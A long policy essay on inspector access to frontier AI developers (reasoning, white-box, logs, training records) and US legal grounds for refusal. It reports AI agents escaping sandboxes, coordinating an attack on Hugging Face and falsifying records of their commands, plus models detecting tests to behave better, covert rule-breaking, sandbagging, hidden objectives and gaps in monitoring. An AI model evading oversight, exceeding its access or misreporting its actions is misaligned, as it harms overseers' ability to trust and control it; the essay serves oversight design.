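Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show customers only a summary of it. The full text can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, refused, or failed on purpose. It also helps people monitor models as they work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study in which monitors caught 80 percent of bad behaviour on average when they could read the reasoning, and 52 percent when they couldn't.

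Competitors can train their own models on a model's written reasoning, so a developer will want inspectors to read it on the company's machines. That would hinder inspectors little, but they can't count on the reasoning being complete. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at solving problems without writing its reasoning down and at controlling what it writes. Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error let a model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8 percent of training episodes, a mistake that can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

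### When the model knows it is a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. If a model behaves better when it detects a likely test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in one of every hundred real tasks. If it can't recognise tests, an inspector who runs 1,000 of them should see about ten violations. If it recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the inspector should expect one violation in every 2,000 tests, and has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none in 1,000. Making the tests more realistic, or stopping the model from acting on its suspicion that it is being tested, helps more than running more tests of the same kind.

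Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning that it secretly broke a rule. When they deleted passages about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The researchers could not have run this experiment just by sending the model questions.

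### Looking inside

Editing a model's written reasoning doesn't help if the model suspects a test but never writes that down. White-box access lets researchers look for the suspicion in the activations, the numbers that pass through a model while it works. They compare the activations when the model is obviously being tested with the activations when it isn't, and train a detector on the difference. In Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos it announced in April, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5 percent of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8 percent. Researchers can then suppress this pattern of activations and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

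*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best comparison of shallow and deep access, a contest at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find the hidden objective a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded, and the one that could only question the model failed. Four teams is a tiny sample. The winners also relied partly on the training data, so the result supports access to training records at least as much as access to the model's internals.

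Even an inspector with complete access can miss serious problems in a model. In the UK AISI study, investigators could examine the models' internals but still couldn't reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's automated checks missed severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that had learned to chase rewards, even though the model readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

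White-box access also burdens a developer more than any other kind of testing. Someone who can see enough of a model's internal workings may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and outsiders need engineers to explain the company's tools. Inspectors therefore have good reason to save it for questions that less demanding methods can't answer, such as whether a model is hiding its awareness of a test.

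### Examining weights without taking them away

An inspector who can do all this on the developer's machines gains little from having a copy of the weights. A copy would guarantee that the developer hadn't substituted a tamer model and wasn't watching the tests, but the inspector can get both assurances in safer ways.

The company could set aside a locked room with a computer that can reach the model but not the internet. Inspectors would bring their own test programs, run them there, and leave with results that both sides had checked for secrets. To check that the company hasn't swapped in a different model, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. They would then compare it with the fingerprint of the model on a working server they picked at random.

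Preventing the developer from watching the inspectors is harder, but the developer mainly needs to know that nobody is taking the weights. It can monitor how much data leaves the room without reading the inspectors' questions. A third party could keep a full record of the session under seal, in case someone later accuses the inspectors of a leak.

Other inspectors already work in similar conditions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the European Central Bank requires banks to give its inspectors a lockable room with workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, lawyers read the other side's source code on the owner's computers. They can't take copies, and the owner logs every visit. An AI inspector would need more than read-only access, because the purpose of the visit is to run the model, but wouldn't need the right to copy the model file.

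Inspectors could do some of this work remotely through a restricted connection that offers white-box tools and keeps the weights on the company's servers. This saves travel, but it sends login details over the internet, where they can be stolen. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't look into, may eventually let inspectors and companies keep their secrets from each other. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues judged in January that such privacy tools still needed to become more efficient for very large computations.

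### Unfavourable and abandoned tests

Much of what inspectors need is outside the model, starting with the developer's own test results. The reports a company chooses to share may leave out bad results. METR once had to rely on a statement from OpenAI that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. A tester who sees the full records can find out whether a test used weak attacks, or whether the company ran it with safeguards on and reported the result as the limit of what the model can do.

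Abandoned tests are harder to find because nobody writes a report on them. A team that stops a test after a few alarming results may truthfully say that it never completed the test. Inspectors could ask for the records of jobs run on the company's computers, which should list every test started, and compare them with the reports.

Lawyers will want to read these documents before handing them over, and some of the documents describe weaknesses that a criminal could use. Developers also worry that anything they write down for evaluators will end up in court. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A clause like the one that protects what banks show their supervisors would deal with many of these concerns.

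### What the logs show

The Hugging Face inquiry illustrates how much logs can reveal and how much work it takes to examine them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

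The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spent six days on site, four more than planned, and the AI agents that did much of the reading used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or access OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. About 10 percent of the activity of the agents under investigation was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed, those agents had used tricks to falsify the record of their own commands.

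This gives inspectors another reason to check a company's logs against outside records. They also need to know what the company isn't logging. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that the agents escaped from.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. At least one would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems worked. Three weeks of one person's time seems a small amount of work for these findings, but they will have gone out of date quickly because Anthropic keeps changing those systems.

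Logs contain employees' messages, customers' data and a good deal of company strategy. Inspectors could start with a random sample and then search the rest for specific events, so that they read only a fraction of the logs.

### Training records and staff

Training records can explain why a model misbehaves. Much of modern training involves giving a model tasks and automatically rewarding good results, and a badly written task can reward cheating. Inspectors could try a random sample of these tasks themselves to see whether they reward cheating. They could also test checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, since a bad habit may be visible halfway through but not by the end, either because it has gone or because the model has stopped writing about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the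 final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face episode, which began much earlier in development.

The tasks and reward settings are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a competitor would gain far less from a sample than from the whole collection. Testing checkpoints is less burdensome than it sounds, because the developer can give testers access to them as it would to any other model and keep training while they work.

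Staff can tell inspectors things that nobody wrote down, such as which alarms people ignore. An inspector who hears one account from a manager and another from an engineer knows where to look next. An hour's conversation takes little of the company's time, but an employee may let slip a secret unrelated to safety. People may also say less when an inspector is around, or move awkward discussions to channels the inspector can't see.

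### A worked example

A hypothetical developer uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. The company tells its regulator that the model never tried to get round its restrictions in 2,000 tests, but an employee says the model does try to in real work. The table shows how much an inspector could establish with each kind of access.

| Access | What the inspector does | What it could settle | What would remain open |
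|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Sets realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task | Confirms the suspicion if the model behaves worse in the realistic ones | Equal results prove little, since the model may recognise both |
| No refusals, and fine-tuning | Looks for hidden abilities | Whether the model is able to get round the restrictions | Whether it would choose to |
| Written reasoning | Counts remarks about being in a test | Whether the model sometimes suspects a test | Suspicions it doesn't write down |
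| White-box | Suppresses the model's awareness of testing and repeats the tests | Whether awareness was improving its behaviour, if violations now appear | If none appear, whether the inspector suppressed the right pattern |
| Logs of internal use | Reads a random sample of real work | Whether it breaks the rules at work, and roughly how often | Anything missing from the logs |
| Training records | Tests checkpoints and the tasks used in training | When the behaviour began and what may have rewarded it | Whether anybody knew |
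| Staff | Interviews the model's users and testers in private | Who knew, and what they did about it | What people won't say |

An inspector would learn the most from the logs. Suppose a model commits no violations in 2,000 tests, but the inspector reads 3,000 randomly chosen work sessions and finds ten. If the model broke the rules at that rate everywhere, it would have only about a one in 800 chance of passing all 2,000 tests, so it almost certainly behaves differently in tests.

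The inspector still wouldn't know why, because the tests may have set easier or less tempting tasks. To find out, the inspector could rerun some of the real tasks as tests. If the violations disappear, the model may be recognising the tests, and the inspector can check that directly with the white-box experiment. With only a black-box account, the inspector would probably have repeated the company's clean result and closed the case.

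If the 3,000 sessions were clean, the inspector could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of violations was below one in 1,000. A model that handles a million sessions a month could still be breaking the rules in hundreds of them. If a tenth of the activity were missing, as at OpenAI, the inspector could learn nothing about that tenth from the sample. The inspector would also need to run targeted searches, for example for every attempt to reach an outside server.

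### What an access law would have to specify

The law should list what inspectors may examine, because developers could dispute whether a general word like "systems" covers model weights. The list should include every model a developer has trained or is training, along with its checkpoints, written reasoning and internal activations. It should also include the results of all tests, finished or not, the records of jobs run on the company's computers, the logs of internal use, and the tasks and reward settings used in training. Inspectors should be able to interview staff in private.

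Apollo Research also wants parity, meaning that outside evaluators get the same tools as the developer's own testers unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need them. This is a good way to keep a law up to date as the tools change. But parity alone would reward a company for giving its own safety staff few tools, so the law should require the list as a minimum and parity in addition.

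The timing of an inspector's access matters as much as its scope. California's and New York's laws make developers review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. The EU's Code calls for a detailed report on a model only when the developer puts it on the market. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act could block a model only when the developer releases it.

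Repeat assessments have a similar weakness. Under the EU's Code, a developer updates its assessment when it has reason to believe the old one no longer holds. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more every day and connects it to new tools. No single change seems important enough to report, but by March the model is quite different.

They suggest two kinds of trigger for the right of access. One is how the model is used, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it into sensitive systems. This matches the risk well, but officials would depend on the company to report it. The other is a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power spent on running the model. Officials could check that more easily, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Congress could use both and let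 the right begin at whichever comes first. For logs and training records, it would be simpler to let the right begin with the training run, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were still being tested.

Inspectors should have continuous access to the logs and at least 20 business days for a full test of a model. The company shouldn't have to stop work in the meantime, unless a regulator with the power to halt a model orders it to. Inspectors should review the model again if it gets new tools or wider permissions, or after a serious incident. Any rule on keeping records should cover checkpoints as well as logs. Storing every checkpoint would be expensive, so the law could require the company to save one at regular intervals.

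The conditions of access should protect the weights without giving the developer a veto. Inspectors would work on the company's machines, take no copies of the weights, and wait a year or more before joining a competitor. A developer that wanted to withhold an item would have to identify it and explain why in writing, and hand over everything else while a judge decided.

A law could give inspectors two rights that were agreed or proposed for outside evaluators in 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, with limited access but a right to explain the limits publicly. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators from several organisations who can say publicly where they disagree with one another and with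 the company's staff. When the evidence is as ambiguous as METR's figures on Anthropic were, a second team with the same access may be worth more than deeper access for the first.

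## Lawful grounds for refusal in the United States

American law gives an AI developer several grounds for refusing at least part of a broad demand for access. The Constitution limits searches, protects property and restricts what the government can make people say. A developer can also argue that its lawyers' work is confidential, or that Congress never gave the official the power to make the demand. Most of these objections would delay or narrow an inspection, but few would stop one that Congress had clearly authorised.

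### Inspectors at the door

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned Norman See's conviction for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. The Court held that inspectors need a warrant to enter areas of a business that are closed to the public, unless the owner agrees.

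Congress can't remove that protection just by writing a right of entry into a law. The federal workplace safety law let inspectors enter without a warrant, and in 1975 an inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. He said the firm had come up in the agency's selection process and that nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the working area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that Barlow could refuse entry to an inspector who had no warrant.

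But the Court also made the warrant easy to get. The government can show that it picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can be a surprise. A law on AI developers could meet this standard by having inspectors visit every company above a spending threshold twice a year, on random dates. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, inspectors would have a specific reason to inspect and wouldn't need the plan.

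If a developer objects to a search under the Fourth Amendment, the government's best response is to get a warrant, which a judge can often issue the same day. The developer would then do better to contest the warrant's scope. For example, a warrant to find out whether AI agents reached the internet in May would cover the logs from May and the accounts needed to read them, but probably not a copy of the model's weights.

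The same limits probably apply to private verifiers. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others. A verifier inspecting an AI company under a federal mandate would be in a similar position.

### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

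In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant. *United States v. Biswell* (1972) concerned a New Mexico pawnbroker with a federal licence to sell sporting guns. A Treasury agent had him open a locked storeroom and found two sawn-off rifles that the licence didn't cover. The Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that inspectors need surprise to trace guns and that a licensed dealer knows to expect inspections.

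*New York v. Burger* (1987), about police officers who checked a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars, set a three-part test for inspecting closely regulated businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by notifying owners to expect inspections and limiting when inspectors come and what they look at.

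The Court has since become stricter. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could face up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this down by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court said it had only ever recognised four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. It said hotels didn't belong with them, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

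An AI developer would argue that it has even less history of regulation than a hotel. That is true today, when a handful of states require safety plans and summaries and no developer needs a licence. But the government has a good reply in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed inspections of a Wisconsin quarry without a warrant. The Court said that the age of a regulatory scheme couldn't be the only test, because inspectors could then never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. A developer whose AI agents had broken into other companies would also struggle to claim that its business is as harmless as a hotel's.

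The requirement of necessity would be harder for the government to meet. Officials would argue that a company can delete logs in minutes. The company would answer that a judge can issue a warrant without notice, so officials could still arrive unannounced. I think a court would probably reject the exception now, but might accept it if Congress had created detailed rules like those in the SAFE AI Act. Legislators would be unwise to rely on the exception. Including a warrant procedure in the law would delay inspectors by a few hours, while omitting it would invite a test case that could hold up every inspection.

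A permanent connection to a developer's logs is more vulnerable to legal challenge than a visit. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month, because the city wanted the records of people it had no reason to suspect. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected truck drivers' similar challenge to mandatory devices that record their hours, but only after finding that trucking is closely regulated. Until a court finds that AI is closely regulated too, it would be safer to have the logs copied continuously to an independent custodian and let inspectors open them with an order.

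### Demands for documents

An official who demands documents faces much weaker limits than one who seeks to enter the premises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Morton Salt and other producers to stop certain pricing practices, then required them to file reports showing that they had complied. The companies objected that this was a fishing expedition. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that a demand could be valid even if it was prompted by "nothing more than official curiosity".

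Logs, internal evaluations and safety procedures would all pass this test easily. A developer has better arguments about the amount requested. A judge is more likely to narrow Alabama's request for all potentially relevant documents and data than a request for the logs of one model over eight weeks. Officials could also demand a model's weights, since a file can count as a document, but a company could object that giving the government a copy would create a burden out of proportion to what the file alone would reveal. That objection would not apply to an order to let officials test the model on the company's machines.

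### Trade secrets as property

Federal courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and judges in lawsuits routinely order companies to produce them under confidentiality conditions. A developer would have a stronger argument that the government is taking its property, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes.

The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research data in order to sell pesticides, and the EPA could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but it found a taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Even for that data, Monsanto could only seek compensation, and couldn't stop the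 EPA from using or disclosing it. The Court found no taking of data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew the terms when it chose to submit it.

The Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), refusing to apply it to a program that took part of farmers' raisin crops. It said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, whereas *Monsanto* concerned hazardous products and information about their hazards. An AI law would be more like the pesticide law in *Monsanto* than the raisin program.

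A takings claim becomes strong when the government can publish the information it collects. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, which it could then publish, and in 2002 a federal appeals court found this an unconstitutional taking. A training method would lose its value if a state published it, but not if an inspector kept it secret.

Courts are still deciding how far this protection extends. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price rises to a state agency, which can publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that the law was not, on its face, a taking of property. By May 2020 companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and the agency had published none of them. The drug makers asked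 the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, one of their questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion, which it does in only about a dozen cases a year, and xAI filed a brief supporting the drug makers (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group on the companies' side).

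xAI has also tried the argument itself. A Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to the public. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that he acknowledged the importance of datasets in training but found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had written it. The company had described its secrets in general terms. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, which made it harder for xAI to say that publication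 would ruin it.

A developer that wants to use this ground therefore has to tell a judge, under seal, exactly which secret it would lose and how. According to Mondaq's commentary, xAI has a better point about retroactivity, because AB 2013 covers systems built before the law existed. Weights a company trained before Congress passed an access law would raise the same issue, but *Monsanto* helps the company only if someone had promised it secrecy.

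### Entry as a taking

A Californian regulation let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a taking of property, however little harm it did. A developer could compare an embedded evaluator with the organisers, since the evaluator would also occupy its premises.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when the government makes them a condition of a permit, licence or registration, citing the laws on drug plants and nuclear materials. Searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment aren't takings either, so an administrative warrant would probably defeat a takings claim. A permanent office for inspectors fits the licensing exception less neatly, because AI developers need no licence. If Congress required them to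 register, as laboratories that handle dangerous germs must, that would remove most of the doubt.

The remedy for a taking is normally money, so a takings claim would seldom keep anyone out. The government would owe only the rental value of a desk and perhaps an office.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, and in the last few years companies have used it to challenge laws that require them to disclose things. How strictly courts review such a law depends on what it makes the company say. For commercial speech, such as facts about a product, the government usually needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves it without going much further than necessary. For opinions on public questions, courts apply strict scrutiny. Laws seldom survive this test, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest means of serving it.

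In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. It found that the reports would force a company to take positions on heated political questions. xAI hoped for the same treatment of AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, but Judge Bernal treated the summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He wrote that there is nothing political about wanting to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning at length.

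Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once the evidence was in, if the summaries proved of little use to customers or the state had asked for more than it needed. He also rejected, for now, the argument that terms like "dataset" were unconstitutionally vague, since xAI used the word without difficulty in its own complaint. xAI appealed, and on 22 July the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief defending the law (*xAI v. Bonta*), arguing that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

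His reasoning depends on a product having customers. An unreleased model has none, so a state that made a company publish facts about such a model would need another justification. It might find one in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws.

Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation had sued (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech because they matter to investors, whether or not a customer ever sees them. The court found that the state probably could not constitutionally require companies to report emissions from suppliers and other third parties, or to publish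 an assessment of their climate-related financial risk. That assessment meant answering what the court called "a speculative and contested policy question", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

This distinction could seriously weaken AI laws that rely on published risk assessments. Judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe requires a prediction, and people disagree about that at least as much as about climate risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to making companies predict future laws, lawsuits and harm to their reputation, and say how climate change should affect their plans. A developer could raise the same objection to a duty to explain how it weighs catastrophic risk. It could also compare a duty to report what customers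 do with its models to the invalid duty to report suppliers' emissions.

Logs of a developer's own agents look much like a factory's emissions data. They record what happened in the developer's operations, and handing them over doesn't require anyone to hold an opinion. This is the government's best answer to a compelled-speech objection, and it is a strong one for inspections generally because inspectors mostly read material that already exists. Any report an inspector writes is the inspector's speech, not the developer's.

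The First Amendment objection to mandatory reporting is weakest when nothing becomes public. Full Value Advisors, an investment manager, refused to file its shareholdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission even in confidence. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the duty to file and declined to consider publication before the commission had decided whether to publish. In the Oregon case, Koh went further and suggested that requirements to report to the government should face strict scrutiny only if they compel political or ideological statements. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, called this unnecessary to the decision and inconsistent with *X Corp.* He thought a company's reasons for a price could reveal its views on fairness and government as well as its costs.

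A promise of confidentiality doesn't always make a demand for information lawful, because disclosure to the government alone can discourage people from associating with one another. California used to require charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential but accidentally put many of the forms online. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected names from every charity and hardly ever used them to investigate fraud. A developer could cite this case if an inspector asked for the political donations of its safety staff or the name of everyone who had ever complained to a journalist, but the case wouldn't help it refuse to say who had approved a test run in July.

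### Demands that punish speech

An otherwise lawful demand can be unlawful because of its motive. In November 2023 the advocacy group Media Matters reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside extremist posts. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation and demanded the group's records. In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking the demand. It found that the demand had already made the group's staff more cautious about what they published, and that Media Matters was likely to prove Paxton was retaliating for its journalism.

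Anthropic could make this First Amendment retaliation argument if the Pentagon, after blacklisting it for refusing certain uses of its models, also sent inspectors. It would have to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the inspection would deter an ordinary company from speaking, and that officials acted because of the speech. Politicians' public statements often provide evidence of motive, as Paxton's did. The argument wouldn't work against a subpoena from a congressional committee, because *Eastland* bars courts from examining the committee's motives.

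The government can best protect itself against claims that it singled out a company by leaving officials no choice about whom to inspect. For example, a law could require inspections of every large developer on a fixed cycle and after any incident that meets a written definition. Protection against such claims is another reason to have the neutral plan that *Barlow's* requires.

### Lawyers' files and internal evaluations

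In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended attorney-client privilege to interviews that a drug company's lawyers held with ordinary employees about bribes abroad. The Court also held that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so officials could question the same employees themselves.

If OpenAI's lawyers had investigated the German wiki, legal privilege would probably have kept officials from reading their notes or their memo to the board. Officials could still have demanded the agents' 15,000 edits, the logs, and the messages in which engineers discussed them. Those messages wouldn't have become privileged just because a lawyer was copied in.

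Most internal evaluations fall outside attorney-client privilege because engineers run them to decide how to train or release a model. A company could seek protection by having its lawyers commission the tests. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that an internal investigation is privileged if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even when regulations required the company to investigate. A test that the company runs on every new model would be difficult to fit into that rule. Documents prepared for a lawsuit are also protected, but a court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

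Developers may also claim a privilege for honest self-criticism, which companies have sought for decades with little success in the federal courts. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to review safety, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. A clause like the one that preserves banks' privilege would encourage frankness more than a new privilege would.

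### Self-incrimination

The Supreme Court ruled in 1906 that companies cannot withhold evidence on the ground that it would incriminate them. Companies in the European Union have limited protection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that even a sole shareholder had to produce his companies' records.

Individuals can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. An engineer who switched off a monitoring system could stay silent in an interview, but the company couldn't withhold the system's records on the same ground. A law can let prosecutors compel testimony by promising not to use it against the witness, though they should make such promises sparingly.

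### No law behind the demand

Currently, the strongest ground for refusal is often that the official has no legal authority to demand access. No federal statute lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) enter an AI company's premises or apply for a warrant to do so. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that a president might use to track and license models, from the Defense Production Act to the rules on dangerous pathogens. It concludes that existing law couldn't support a complete system of oversight.

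A developer could object on several grounds to a demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the most promising of these laws. When President Biden used it to require AI reports, Republican politicians and industry groups argued that this was unlawful because the act is about production and AI presented no emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought these arguments weak, but the government had mostly used the section to survey particular industries and had last surveyed AI in 1994. The section also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance and to confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that had already given the same results to CAISI could object to a second demand on that ground.

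Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they have become less willing to fill gaps in a regulator's powers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found such a gap in the draft Great American AI Act. The regulator could have punished a developer for denying an auditor access to its records, but the draft didn't clearly require the developer to act if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Bullock wanted Congress to give the regulator explicit power to require action.

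A developer could also object to private verifiers on the related ground that Congress can't give government power to a private body. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this objection in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company collected money for telephone subsidies but a federal agency kept the final decisions. A law under which verifiers examine a developer and report to the Under Secretary should therefore survive the objection, but one that let a verifier shut down a model on its own authority might not.

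### State inspectors

A developer may argue that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law. There is no general federal law on AI safety yet, and the president can't override a state law by executive order alone. The argument would become strong if Congress passed something like the draft that Bullock reviewed. For three years, that draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It defined development to include training models and testing them before deployment, which covers most of what California's proposed auditors would examine.

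Without such a law, the developer could argue that states may not burden interstate commerce. Challengers of California's climate laws also made this argument, but it has been hard to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even if they were raised in other states. It would be harder still to win against California inspectors visiting offices in California. Illinois inspectors would have more trouble, because they have no power to enter a building in San Francisco and would have to rely on the companies' wish to do business in Illinois. Government contractors have the separate defence that GEO Group used in Tacoma.

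The table gives a rough estimate of how strong each ground would be, and what Congress or a state could write to weaken it.

| Ground | Strength | What a law could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No warrant | Strong at the door, weak once a judge has issued one | Provide for quick warrants without notice, on a neutral schedule |
| Demand too broad | Fair against "all documents", weak against named logs | List the records, and define terms like "internal use" |
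| Trade secrets as property | Weak if officials keep them confidential, strong if they publish them | Limit publication, punish leaks, provide compensation |
| Entry as a taking | Weak | Make inspection a condition of registering |
| Compelled speech | Weak for existing records, strong for published opinions on disputed risks | Ask for records, and keep risk assessments confidential |
| Retaliation | Strong with evidence of motive | Fixed triggers and written reasons |
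| Legal privilege | Strong for lawyers' advice, weak for routine tests and logs | Preserve the privilege against everyone else, and set a deadline for listing withheld papers |
| No statutory power | Strong for most federal demands now | Name the powers and the penalty for refusing |
| Federal pre-emption | Weak until Congress acts | State expressly whether states may inspect |
| Self-incrimination | None for the company, real for its employees | Allow immunity for witnesses |

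Legislators should also state that each duty remains in force if a court strikes down another. The Ninth Circuit sent the climate case back for a judge to decide whether the valid duties can remain without the one on third parties' emissions. If they can't, WilmerHale notes, the whole law on emissions could be struck down. An AI law that combined log inspection with published risk assessments could likewise lose both if a court found one invalid.

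### How to object, and who waits

When an inspector arrives, a company can ask for the inspector's credentials and legal authority, and say that it doesn't consent. Where the law requires a warrant, officials can't punish the company for insisting on one. Once the inspector returns with a warrant, the company can let the inspector in under protest and challenge the warrant afterwards, or it can refuse entry and ask the judge to cancel the warrant, at the risk of contempt if the judge disagrees.

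A company that wants to contest an FTC demand for documents normally has to petition the commission within 20 days of receiving it, or before the compliance date if that comes sooner. If the commission rejects the petition and the company still refuses, the commission must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. Under *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the company must be able to get this review before it suffers any penalty. A developer can therefore delay handing over documents, sometimes for months, even if its argument is poor. If it loses and complies, it can still appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) that compliance doesn't make an appeal moot, because a court can order the government to return or destroy what it received.

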